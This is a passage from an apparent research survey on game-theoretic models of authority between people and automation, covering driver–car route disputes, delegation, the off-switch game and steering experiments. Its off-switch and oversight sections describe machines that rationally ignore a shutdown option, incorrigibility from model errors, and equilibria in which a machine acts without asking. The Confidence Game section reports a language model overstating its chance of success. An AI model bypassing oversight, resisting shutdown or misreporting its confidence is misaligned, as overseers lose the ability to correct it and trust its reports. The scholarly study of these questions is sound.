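Animals seem to use such asymmetries. Maynard Smith showed that a difference that doesn't affect who would win a long contest, such as who arrived first, can settle the contest immediately. He cites an experiment by Kummer with hamadryas baboons, in which a male who had watched another male pair with a female did not challenge him. When Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept his partner. A rule that the person goes first, or that the car does, could work in the same way for drivers and cars.

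Equal authority is only one of many equilibria in this game, so someone has to choose it. Unlike a biologist, a designer can make that choice, because the automation will follow whatever rule it is given. If it follows the rule with k = 0, a driver's best reply is to use the same thresholds. But a designer could also program the aggressive rule, and drivers who learned how the car behaved would then do best to become timid.

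### Authority before and at the deadline

Rothfuß classifies negotiation as giving the human more authority than the automation, because the negotiating automation always concedes in the end. An automation that follows the war of attrition might not concede, so that model gives the automation more authority than the human.

The concession formula favours the human in negotiation, but the threshold formula does not favour the automation in the war of attrition, because every finite loss in the two-route game has a finite threshold. An automation that follows the threshold formula therefore also gives way eventually.

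With a deadline of 12 seconds and a penalty of 0.5 for each second of the dispute, the automation concedes before the deadline if its loss is below about 4.2. If its losses follow the Rayleigh distribution, it would hold out past 12 seconds in only about 11 per cent of disputes, even against a driver who never gave way. If both sides followed the formula, they would still disagree at 12 seconds in just over 1 per cent of disputes.

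The cost function c(t) = t/(12 − t) removes even these cases, because it grows without limit as the deadline approaches. With this cost, the automation waits 4.8, 8.3 and 10.1 seconds for losses of 2, 3 and 4, and just under 11.9 seconds for a loss of 10. It always concedes before the deadline, as a negotiating automation does. Rothfuß's definition requires the cost to stay finite, but a steep enough finite rise has the same effect if the designer knows the automation's largest possible loss. Rothfuß suggests adding a steep rise just before the deadline when an application needs an agreement.

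The war of attrition favours the automation because the automation makes the final decision. In the driving simulator, Rothfuß gave the final decision to the automation in the attrition design and to the driver in the negotiation design. The table shows the effect of this difference in a two-route dispute with a driver who never gives way and a penalty of 0.5 per second.

| Automation | Result if the driver has the last word | Result if the automation has the last word |
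|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Driver's route, before 12 s | Driver's route, before 12 s |
| Attrition, loss of 4 | Driver's route, at 10.7 s | Driver's route, at 10.7 s |
| Attrition, loss of 5 | Driver's route, at 12 s | Automation's route, at 12 s |

The automation prevails only in the bottom right-hand cell. If the driver has the final say, the attrition design favours the human just as negotiation does, because a driver who refuses to give way always wins. Rothfuß acknowledges that the attrition model does not guarantee an agreement and that the designer must decide separately who has the final say.

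The table also assumes that the last word does not affect what happens before the deadline, which is unlikely if the two sides are rational. An automation with a loss of 4 that has waited until 10.7 seconds and is certain to win at 12 should not give way. Waiting the remaining 1.3 seconds adds a loss of about 0.7 but avoids the loss of 4. A driver who realises this has less reason to wait, so the thresholds calculated without a deadline are no longer an equilibrium.

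Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) shows that adding a time limit to the game, however distant, leaves a single equilibrium, in which the side that seems weaker beforehand almost always gives up immediately. This can happen even when that side has more at stake in the particular dispute. A tiny chance that a player will fight forever has the same effect. By this reasoning, a driver who believed that cars usually have more at stake in the route would rarely contest it, and the car would have most of the authority without ever overruling the driver.

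One difference between the models does come from the mathematics. In the negotiation model, a driver can refuse every concession without losing utility, because the utilities ignore waiting time. The war of attrition includes it. Against an automation that follows the Rayleigh thresholds, with no deadline, waiting lowers the utility of a driver who never gives way by 2.5 on average. A driver who would lose 3 by conceding still gains about 0.5 this way, less than the 0.8 from following the threshold. A driver who would lose 2 ends up 0.5 worse off than by conceding at once. The model therefore gives drivers a reason to let minor disputes go, provided that they mind waiting as much as it assumes.

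## Theory: when a person decides whether to delegate

Delegation settles who will decide before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute, whereas negotiation and the war of attrition settle each dispute as it arises. A driver who lets the car choose the route for a whole journey does not have to negotiate at every junction, but must judge in advance how well the car will choose and how closely its objectives match the driver's.

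### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish two senses of authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, which is decision authority in the sense used so far. Real authority is effective control over decisions. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but if the boss knows much less than the subordinate and their aims are not too far apart, the boss does better to approve it. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

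A driver who has the right to refuse any proposed route but knows nothing about the traffic is in the same position. The driver accepts because refusing would mean picking a route blindly, so a legal right to override protects only formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole list several things that increase a subordinate's real authority, including a superior with too much to oversee and decisions too urgent to investigate. Both apply to a driver a few seconds from a junction. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that an AI system can acquire real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame them, even if managers approve every decision. For example, a car that shows the driver only three of ten possible routes has already ruled out the other seven.

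The effort of checking has a similar effect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's advice or solve the problem alone at a cost λ. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, the person does at least as well by accepting when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose a driver who studies the map finds the best route 90 per cent of the time, the automation finds it 85 per cent of the time, and studying costs 0.1. Accepting is worth 0.85 and studying 0.80, so the driver accepts despite being the better judge.

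### Giving the decision to a person or an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who must give the final decision to either a human agent or an AI. For example, the principal could be a haulage company and the agent a lorry driver who might prefer a route through a friend's town at lunchtime.

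| Option | Value to the company | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The company's favourite | B | βb |
| The driver's favourite | αB | b |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A bad option | A large loss | A large loss |

The numbers α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and measure how well the two sides' aims agree. At first nobody knows which option is which. The AI finds out with probability E, at no cost, and identifies the company's favourite. The driver finds out with probability e, which the driver sets by working harder or less hard, at a cost g(e). Whichever side lacks the decision reports what it has found, and the other side chooses. The company's expected payoff is

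- if the driver decides: e·αB + (1 − e)·E·B
- if the AI decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB

These differ only when both sides have found out, because then each would choose a different option. For any fixed effort, the company therefore does at least as well by letting the AI decide. But the driver's effort depends on who decides. The driver's best effort satisfies

- if the driver decides: g′(e) = (1 − βE)·b
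- if the AI decides: g′(e) = (1 − E)·b

When the AI decides, the driver's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing. A driver without authority therefore has less reason to learn, and Athey and colleagues describe the temptation as falling "asleep at the wheel". This is the out-of-the-loop problem again, but here it results from a sensible choice by the driver and not from boredom. If e_H and e_AI are the driver's efforts under the two arrangements, and α is greater than E, the AI should decide when

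(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI

If α is no greater than E, the AI should always decide.

Suppose B = b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5, and the disutility of effort is e²/2. The driver's effort is then 1 − 0.5E with authority and 1 − E without it.

| AI's reliability, E | Effort if driver decides | Effort if AI decides | Company's payoff if driver decides | Company's payoff if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
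| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If the AI is right half the time, the company should let the driver decide. If the driver's effort were 0.5 under both arrangements, letting the driver decide would bring the company only 0.70, so the whole advantage comes from the driver's extra effort.

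The company would also do better with no AI than with one whose reliability is 0.50 or 0.75. The example exaggerates this, because a driver without an AI finds the answer every time. Athey and colleagues show that a more reliable AI always helps the company if the driver's aims differ enough from its own, or if the driver's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

A biased AI can sometimes help the company too. Suppose the driver decides, E is 0.5, and half of the AI's recommendations are now for an option worth 0.8 to the company and 0.1 to the driver. The driver works harder to avoid relying on them, which raises effort from 0.75 to 0.85 and the company's payoff from 0.80 to 0.83. Removing the AI would still be better for the company, with a payoff of 0.90. Athey and colleagues call this an "antagonistic" AI. It seems a poor idea for a car, because drivers could respond by switching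 the system off or buying a different car. The model excludes these responses by assuming the agent always stays.

The company could instead pay the driver to stay alert, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the result, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose checking costs a worker 1 and always catches an error. A bonus of 10 for a correct result makes checking worthwhile if the AI errs one time in ten, but the bonus must be 1,000 if it errs one time in a thousand.

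### The off-switch game

In the haulage example, the company chooses who makes the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can make this choice itself. The machine can take a possible action at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, telling the person what it intends to do and letting the person approve the action or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

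Suppose the action is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

- **Acting** is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0.
- **Switching off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring to a perfect judge** is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The machine gains 0.8 by deferring, the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with this objective never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if the action could be either good or bad. The argument is the same as for the value of information, since the person's choice reveals whether the action is worth taking.

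People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability p, deferring is worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 2 × p = 1.8 − 2.6p

This exceeds 1.0 only when p is below about 0.31. If the person errs more often than that, the machine gives them no say, even though its only objective is their welfare.

The threshold also depends on how confident the machine is. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.95, acting is worth 2.75 and deferring 2.85 − 2.95p, so the machine should defer only if p is below about 0.03. A machine that is certain has no reason to defer to a person who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the person is not fully rational, the machine must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch enabled.

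A constant error rate is crude, because people are less likely to get important decisions wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use the quantal response formula from Zhao and Zhu's driving model. With only two choices, the person approves an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/n))

where a larger n means less reliable choices. With n = 1, the person approves the good action 95 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time, and deferring is worth 1.62. With n = 4, these chances are 68 and 38 per cent, deferring is worth only 0.92, and the machine should act.

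If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π′(U) is how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the machine would otherwise have done. If the person's choices track the action's value, the machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about that value. It has more reason to ignore the person when it is confident about the action and the person overrules it erratically. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

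Making every machine so uncertain that it always defers loses value when the action is very likely to be good and the person sometimes errs. If the action is good with probability 0.95 and the person errs one time in ten, acting has an expected value of 2.75 and deferring about 2.56. A machine whose designer had fixed its estimate of that probability at 0.6 would still defer, and lose about 0.2 each time.

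*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in a machine's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the machine certain that an action is worth +3. If the person errs one time in ten, the machine calculates that acting is worth 3.0 and deferring 2.7, so it acts. With the true probabilities, acting is worth 1.0 and deferring 1.54. Carey argues for systems that would obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module worked correctly, even if the rest of the machine's beliefs were wrong.

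*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty. It ranks accepting correction above the machine's task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh accepting correction.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information. In the route dispute, the driver and the automation each have information the other lacks, and this changes the result even if both have the same goal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues show this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) with a machine that helps someone delete files. Only the person observes whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine observes whether the deletion program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

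| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the program is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should approve, because it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the machine instead runs legacy programs without asking and defers only on modern ones, the average rises to 7/4. A perfectly rational person and a machine with identical goals therefore do best here when the machine sometimes acts without asking the person.

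Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision alone without any loss. They also found cases in which, counterintuitively, giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the machine defer less. Allowing limited communication can have the same effect.

*Human Control* (2023) includes a related condition. Its proof that an assistant of this kind will respect shutdown requires, among other things, that the assistant know what the person has observed. A car does not meet this condition if its driver has just noticed a lorry that the sensors missed.

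These results also assume that consulting the person does not reduce the payoff. If it lowered the payoff by 1 in the earlier example, deferring to a perfect judge would be worth only 0.8, less than acting.

### Acting or asking

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes a penalty for consultation and models repeated interaction. At each step, a fixed, already trained AI system proposes an action. The machine chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can correct the action or shut the machine down only if the machine asks and the person oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, even if the person chose to oversee. The person's authority therefore depends on whether the machine asks.

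The main theorem has two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that a single function Φ records every change in value that either side can bring about alone. The two sides' values then have the form

V_A = Φ + U_A and V_H = Φ + U_H

where U_A depends only on the person's strategy and U_H only on the machine's. The second is the ask-burden condition, which requires that U_H does not fall when the machine switches from asking to acting. Under these conditions, if the machine does at least as well by acting instead of asking in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off.

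To see why the theorem holds, suppose the switch raises the machine's value by 2. The person's strategy is unchanged, so U_A is unchanged and Φ must have risen by 2. The person's value therefore rises by 2 plus the change in U_H, which the ask-burden condition requires to be zero or positive. If the person valued being consulted, and U_H fell by 3, the person would lose 1 and the theorem would not apply.

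The theorem depends largely on its conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give the person and the machine the same reward, but the theorem is then obvious, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They also describe a version with different rewards in which the person can correct the machine only by shutting it down. That version requires the proposed action to be worth at least as much to the person as to the machine, so it excludes disputes in which the action is worth more to the machine.

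The guarantee weakens if the two sides' rewards are only nearly the same. When each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 20, although the two rewards never differ by more than 0.1 per step.

A second theorem concerns a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If any pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that cost alone without giving up safety. But this need not be the pair that the two sides settle on. With a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the shared reward at a dangerous step is:

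| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine acts** | −50.0 | −50.1 |
| **Machine asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the machine to ask and the person to oversee, but also for the machine to act and the person to trust. If the person does not oversee, the machine gains 0.1 by acting without asking, and if the machine does not ask, the person gains 0.1 by not overseeing. The main theorem holds here, since acting is better for both sides once the person trusts, yet both lose 50 when the machine acts and the person trusts. Even with identical goals, the machine and the person must coordinate to avoid this loss.

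Overman and Bayati ran two simulations. The first, which produced the penalties in the table, used a grid world in which the original system walked through lava. The simulated person and machine both learned by trial and error, and violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. In the second, one language model played the machine and another the person in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The machine asked at 99.4 per cent of risky points and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. No people took part, and both language models learned from the same reward, so the test does not show whether a tired supervisor would keep checking.

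Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information to this game. A warehouse robot proposes a fast way to take an item from a high shelf. Only the robot can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound, and only the operator knows how much she values speed and safety. The action is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. She thinks it is broken with probability 0.3, so the action's expected value is 49.

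In Tong's example the bracket is broken. If the operator treats a request for oversight as uninformative, she will approve the action, because she would intervene only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above about 0.34. The robot can predict that asking would bring a penalty of 100 without changing her decision, so it does not ask, and the stack falls. If both sides instead understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, the operator stops the robot at once.

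Real supervisors would presumably take an unusual request as a warning. The failure Tong describes seems most likely in systems that ask so often that people stop reading the requests. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents or from requests she at first ignored, but Tong leaves the best strategy for repeated play as an open problem.

### Which results need shared goals

In the off-switch game, in Garber and colleagues' extension of it, and in Tong's model, the machine values exactly what the person values. The argument for deferring fails without that assumption. In the route dispute, for example, automation that gets 7 from route D and 1 from route A gains nothing by letting the driver choose A. Overman and Bayati's main theorem allows the two sides' rewards to differ, but only within a potential game that meets the ask-burden condition. Athey and colleagues let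 the human agent's aims differ from the principal's, but their AI serves the principal unless it is biased.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) drops the assumption of shared goals. An AI agent reports how likely it is to succeed at a task, and a user then delegates the task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, whether or not it succeeds. If success is worth 10 to her, doing the task herself costs 4 and the fee is 1, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 0.7.

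Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period game that Arghal and colleagues solve. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. Arghal and colleagues also gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this reporting destroyed 68 per cent of the gains from delegation, and that a more sophisticated user could recover less than half of that loss.

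Other work examines how much a person can safely delegate to a system whose goals may differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect agreement on values, but finds that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational despite moderate disagreement if the AI is accurate enough. For example, a driver might let the car choose the motorway but choose the last few streets themselves. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the designer does not know whether the AI is trying to help or to harm, and limits the possible damage by restricting the AI's information and discretion.

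*Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) gives a reason to leave some decisions to people even when an algorithm could make them all. In its model, the decisions depend on information from a self-interested agent, whose reports stay informative only because a person with discretion might handle the case. Full automation is therefore never the best choice for someone concerned with the worst outcome.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes using Bayesian learning to continually adjust an AI's authority with experience. This suits an AI whose ability is unknown but whose reports are honest. An AI paid for each delegated task is a harder case. In the Confidence Game, the user already updates her beliefs after every result, but she sees a result only when she delegates. An agent that expects to fail can therefore sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and letting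 her do the task herself.

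## Measured behaviour: do drivers steer as the games predict?

The steering games use a driver's target path and cost weights to predict how the driver will steer. Researchers cannot measure the weights directly, so they must infer them from recorded steering before they can test the games.

### Inferring a driver's weights

The worked steering game, in which the driver wants the car at 1 and the automation wants it at 0, shows how the inference works. If the automation's weight on position error is 1 and the driver's is q_H, the driver's steering in the Nash equilibrium is

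u_H = 2q_H/(2 + q_H)

Suppose a researcher measures a driver's steering as 0.60, 0.68 and 0.72 in three trials. The researcher can try a weight, calculate the steering it predicts, and adjust the weight until the root-mean-square error stops falling. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and measurement.

| Weight tried | Predicted steering | Error |
|---|---|---|
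| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The best-fitting weight is 1. Engineers call this an inverse game, because the usual calculation runs from costs to actions.

For a moving car, testing each trial weight requires solving the game again. Varga's adaptive loop avoids this by calculating the weights directly from each side's estimated responses. In the worked example, the driver's weight is u_H/(1 − x).

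Either method will find a best-fitting weight for any driver, even one who isn't minimising a cost function. The evidence for a model is therefore how little error remains after fitting, and whether a rival model leaves more.

### Six drivers in a simulator

Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, recorded six test drivers in a fixed-base (motionless) driving simulator while an automated controller intervened in the steering. They fitted the Nash strategy to the steering-wheel angles and identified its control weights. The fitted strategy reproduced the trend of the drivers' steering and of the car's sideways movement. It also represented the steering better than the classic strategy long used to model drivers.

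Na and Cole also derived a Stackelberg strategy, but compared it with the Nash strategy only in simulation, where the two produced different steering. The experiment therefore supports the Nash strategy over the classic one, but does not show whether a Stackelberg strategy would have fitted the six drivers just as well.

*Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) compared a Nash model with a conventional optimal-control model by fitting both to six drivers' steering in a simulator. Both models assume that the driver minimises a cost function, but only the Nash model treats the automation as another player. The Nash model had significantly lower fitting errors for three of the six drivers, and the two models did equally well for the other three.

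A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but even a very small improvement can be significant if it is consistent. Six people are also too few to show how many drivers benefit from the game model. If three of the six do, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to seven in eight.

Na, Cole and Li (2022) compared two driver models with Nash-equilibrium properties but different assumptions about how drivers steer. Six people in a fixed-base simulator responded to lane changes that an automated controller initiated. Both models captured the trend of all six drivers' steering equally well, but they were worse at reproducing the overshoot and oscillation in two drivers' steering. Adding a model of the arm's muscles and nerves improved the fit. Some of what the game models missed therefore probably came from the physical response of drivers'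 arms rather than from their decisions.

The three papers cover at most 18 drivers, and fewer if any took part in more than one study. A simulator that does not move also leaves out the sideways acceleration of a real lane change and the danger of a crash.

### Why different models fit the same steering

Two models can fit a recording equally well because the researcher adjusts the weights separately for each. In the worked example, a driver who leads, knowing how the automation will respond, steers 2q_H/(4 + q_H). A leading driver with a weight of 2 therefore steers 2/3, as do a Nash driver with a weight of 1 and a driver with a weight of 2 who plans as if the automation were absent. All three models fit the measurements above with the same error of 0.05.

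Changing the automation does help distinguish the three models. The last column shows the effect of raising the automation's weight from 1 to 3 while the driver's stays the same. Recording more lane changes of different sizes would not help, because in all three models the steering grows in proportion to the distance of the driver's target.

| Driver | Fitted weight | Steering, automation's weight 1 | Steering, automation's weight 3 |
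|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the automation | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Nash | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Leads | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The Nash driver pushes harder against the stronger automation, while the leading driver expects the automation to cancel three quarters of any steering and so puts in less effort.

To distinguish a Nash driver from a leading one, an experiment needs automation that responds to the driver, with at least two settings for how strongly it responds. If the automation carries out a preset steering movement regardless of what the driver does, a leader has no response to anticipate, and the two kinds of driver behave identically.

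More realistic models have the same problem. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, simulated a driver and an automated system that both apply torque to one steering wheel to keep a car in its lane at 20 metres per second. They chose the weights, then tried to recover them from the simulated steering. The table compares the driver's true weights with another set under which the same steering is also a Nash equilibrium.

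| Driver's weight on | True value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the lane centre | 1.0 | 0.308 |
| Error in heading | 0.5 | 0.801 |
| Steering angle | 0.1 | −0.991 |
| The driver's own effort | 2.0 | 0.967 |
| The automation's effort | 0.5 | 0.237 |

In the true set of weights, the penalty for being off-centre is twice the penalty for pointing the wrong way, whereas in the alternative set it is less than half. The alternative set also rewards large steering angles, which is hard to believe of a driver. Requiring every weight to be positive would exclude the alternative set, but infinitely many all-positive sets close to the true one would remain.

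Another set of weights that Kumar and Reddy recovered allowed a second Nash equilibrium, in which both the driver and the automation steered differently from the recording. An engineer who fitted those weights to past steering could therefore mispredict future steering.

They also tested the effect of modelling the physics wrongly. In their car, the steering angle follows immediately from the two torques. When they instead modelled it as changing gradually, none of the equilibria for the inferred weights reproduced the recorded steering. Effects of the steering mechanism had been attributed to the two sides' preferences, much as an overshoot may be attributed to the driver's preferences when a driver model leaves out the arms.

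### Experiments with known costs

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by giving people a cost function instead of inferring one. Chasnov and colleagues did this by showing the cost as the height of a bar on a screen. Both cost functions are then known, so there is no weight left to adjust. The predicted action for the person is −0.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.2 if the person leads.

In the experiment, 20 people each played against a machine at seven speeds. They ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine did not move, and near the human-led equilibrium when it was fast. In both cases, their actions differed significantly from what the other equilibrium predicted, but not from what the nearby one predicted.

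The participants had the same instructions throughout. They could reach the leader's outcome by moving the cursor until the bar was shortest, without knowing that anything was following them. Whether a person looks like a Nash player or a leader may therefore depend more on how fast the machine responds than on how the person thinks.

A second experiment, with another 20 people, measured more directly how people responded to the machine. The machine followed the same rule in two successive trials, with a small constant added in the second, and compared how far its own action and the person's had shifted. Under the first rule, the machine copied the person's action. For this rule, the cost functions imply that someone who treated the machine's action as fixed would move a third as far as the machine, in the same direction, while someone who allowed for the rule would move a fifth as far, in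 the opposite direction. The estimates did not differ significantly from the second prediction. A similar test in a car would add a small, known change to the automation's steering rule and measure the driver's response.

*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes four more online experiments of this kind, in which the person and the machine each controlled one or two quantities and the person tried to keep a circle small. Assigning the person a goal makes such tests precise, but in a real car the researcher does not know the driver's goal.

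A good fit to a Nash equilibrium is also weak evidence of strategic reasoning. Pairs of players mostly reached Nash outcomes in movement games run by Braun and colleagues, who point out that Nash equilibria can also arise in the population dynamics of microorganisms, which do not reason. A driver who corrects each unwanted movement of the car and eases off when steering becomes tiring might likewise settle near an equilibrium without considering the automation's objective.

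### Larger samples and physical robots

*A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* uses a larger sample of 30 people, also in a driving simulator. It combines the Nash steering game with a map of the danger each driver perceives, based on how severe an injury a crash might cause and how that risk fades with distance. The combined model had the lowest prediction errors of those compared and captured differences between individuals. Adding the map seems sensible because perceived danger can change both the path a driver wants and how hard the driver steers. But the map may account for much of the improvement, so the result does not necessarily add support for the game.

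The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026), in which people followed a moving target on a screen by bending one wrist up and down while a motorised exoskeleton helped them. The robot repeatedly estimated the human cost weights that best explained the last few moments of movement and torque, then used them to plan its own torque. The researchers set the weight on human effort to 1, because multiplying all of a person's weights by the same number would not change the predicted behaviour.

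In a basic check of the method, ten people followed the target actively for one minute and stayed passive for another. The estimated weight on position error rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped to a low value when they were passive, as it should.

Another 20 people then worked with the robot without being told how much to contribute. About 74 per cent of the variation in their estimated weights came from differences between people, and the rest from differences between trials by the same person. The weights thus reflect something fairly stable about how each person works with the robot, which is useful for a machine that adapts to its user.

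The model's predictions of people's torque were off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because it underestimated how hard they were pushing. Hafs and colleagues think the likely cause is noise in human movement, which their model leaves out. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) proposes estimating the noise together with the cost weights, and notes that researchers have hardly explored this for interactions between several players.

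In a third experiment, the same 20 people worked with four levels of assistance, which the researchers set by changing how heavily the robot's cost function weighted human effort. As assistance increased, people applied less torque, and their estimated weight on position error also fell. Their ranking stayed roughly the same across the three lower levels but not at the highest, where the robot took the lead and people became more passive.

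The falling weight is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. If people had fixed cost functions and played the Nash equilibrium, more assistance would reduce their torque but leave their weights unchanged. Either people cared less about errors when the robot was correcting them, or the falling weight reflects some other change that the model omits.

Hafs and colleagues see their results as compelling evidence that people control such interactions in a game-like way, though they acknowledge that a person's strategy may differ considerably from their algorithm. The experiments more clearly support the weaker claim that people adjust to a robot consistently and predictably.

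It is also harder to tell a Nash driver from a leading one when the driver's weight changes with the automation. The test in the earlier table compares steering under two automation settings and assumes that the driver's weight is the same in both. If a Nash driver's weight fell from 1 to 0.5 when the automation became stronger, the driver would steer 0.44, as the leading driver does, instead of 0.80.

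Varga's adaptive controller continually estimates the operator's weights as they change. In a two-minute simulation of a vehicle with a mechanical arm, the operator became less attentive halfway through, and their weight on the arm's position error dropped from 50 to 0.5. The controller detected the weaker response and gave more help, which reduced the arm's tracking error to about a tenth of its value without adaptation. However, the simulated operator followed the model exactly. Varga also tried the controller with a person using a joystick and found more accurate tracking, but presents this as a proof of concept and plans a study with many participants.

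### From cost weights to authority

Fitted weights can be useful for prediction even if they are inexact. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) shows that the error in predicted Nash behaviour grows in proportion to the errors in the weights and the difference between the new system and the original, provided both are small enough. Experiments with real robots supported this. An engineer might therefore use weights fitted in one car to predict how a driver would respond to an intervention in a similar car.

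Such a prediction does not settle how much authority the driver should have. In the worked game, the driver has a weight of 1. Using the same model of the driver, one designer could calculate that setting the automation's weight to 0 would let the driver take the car to 0.50, and another that raising it to 8 would hold the car at 0.10. Both might be right about where the car would go.

To choose between them, the designers would need to know whose path was safer. A driver who swerves to avoid a lorry that the sensors missed may steer just like one who swerves at a shadow, and both would then have the same fitted weights.

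## Measured behaviour: how do people give way?

The negotiation model and the war of attrition both predict when a person will give up a favourite option and accept the next one. Recordings of steering cannot test these predictions because they do not show anyone choosing among distinct options. The main test of both models is a study Rothfuß ran in early summer 2020.

### Twelve seconds to agree

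Rothfuß had planned for pairs of people to negotiate with each other, but pandemic restrictions in Germany kept them from meeting in one room. Participants instead received a program by email and negotiated with it. Each of the four buttons on the screen stood for an option and showed its utility to the participant, from 1 to 7. Clicking a button offered that option, and participants could not withdraw an offer. They had 12 seconds to reach an agreement with the program, and a shrinking bar showed the time left. Participants received the utility of the agreed option, or nothing if time ran out.

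The program first offered the option with the highest utility for it, then conceded at a rate of 1, so its target utility fell linearly. Participants did not know its utilities or its concession rule. In some disputes it offered only one or two options and then stopped conceding, so that people would not assume it always gave in.

Rothfuß left out three of the 27 participants who had not tried to get the highest utility. Each of the remaining 24 faced 24 disputes in the first recorded part of the study and another 24 in the second. In the second part they could also double-click or triple-click to mark an offer as important, which reduced their utility by one or two units.

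Most people made their first offer within two seconds, but they differed widely in what they did next. In disputes where someone conceded at least twice, the fitted concession rate averaged 0.2 and ranged from 0.0016 to 0.9, always below the program's rate of 1. At least five of the 24 made their second offer only in the last second. Most people therefore conceded late. Rothfuß notes that this is consistent with earlier research.

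The option to mark offers as important made little difference. A quarter of the participants never used it, and about a third used it intensively. Five people conceded at a significantly different rate in the second part, and four of them had waited until the last second in the first part. They may have changed tactics with practice, since the two parts always came in the same order.

### How closely the models fit

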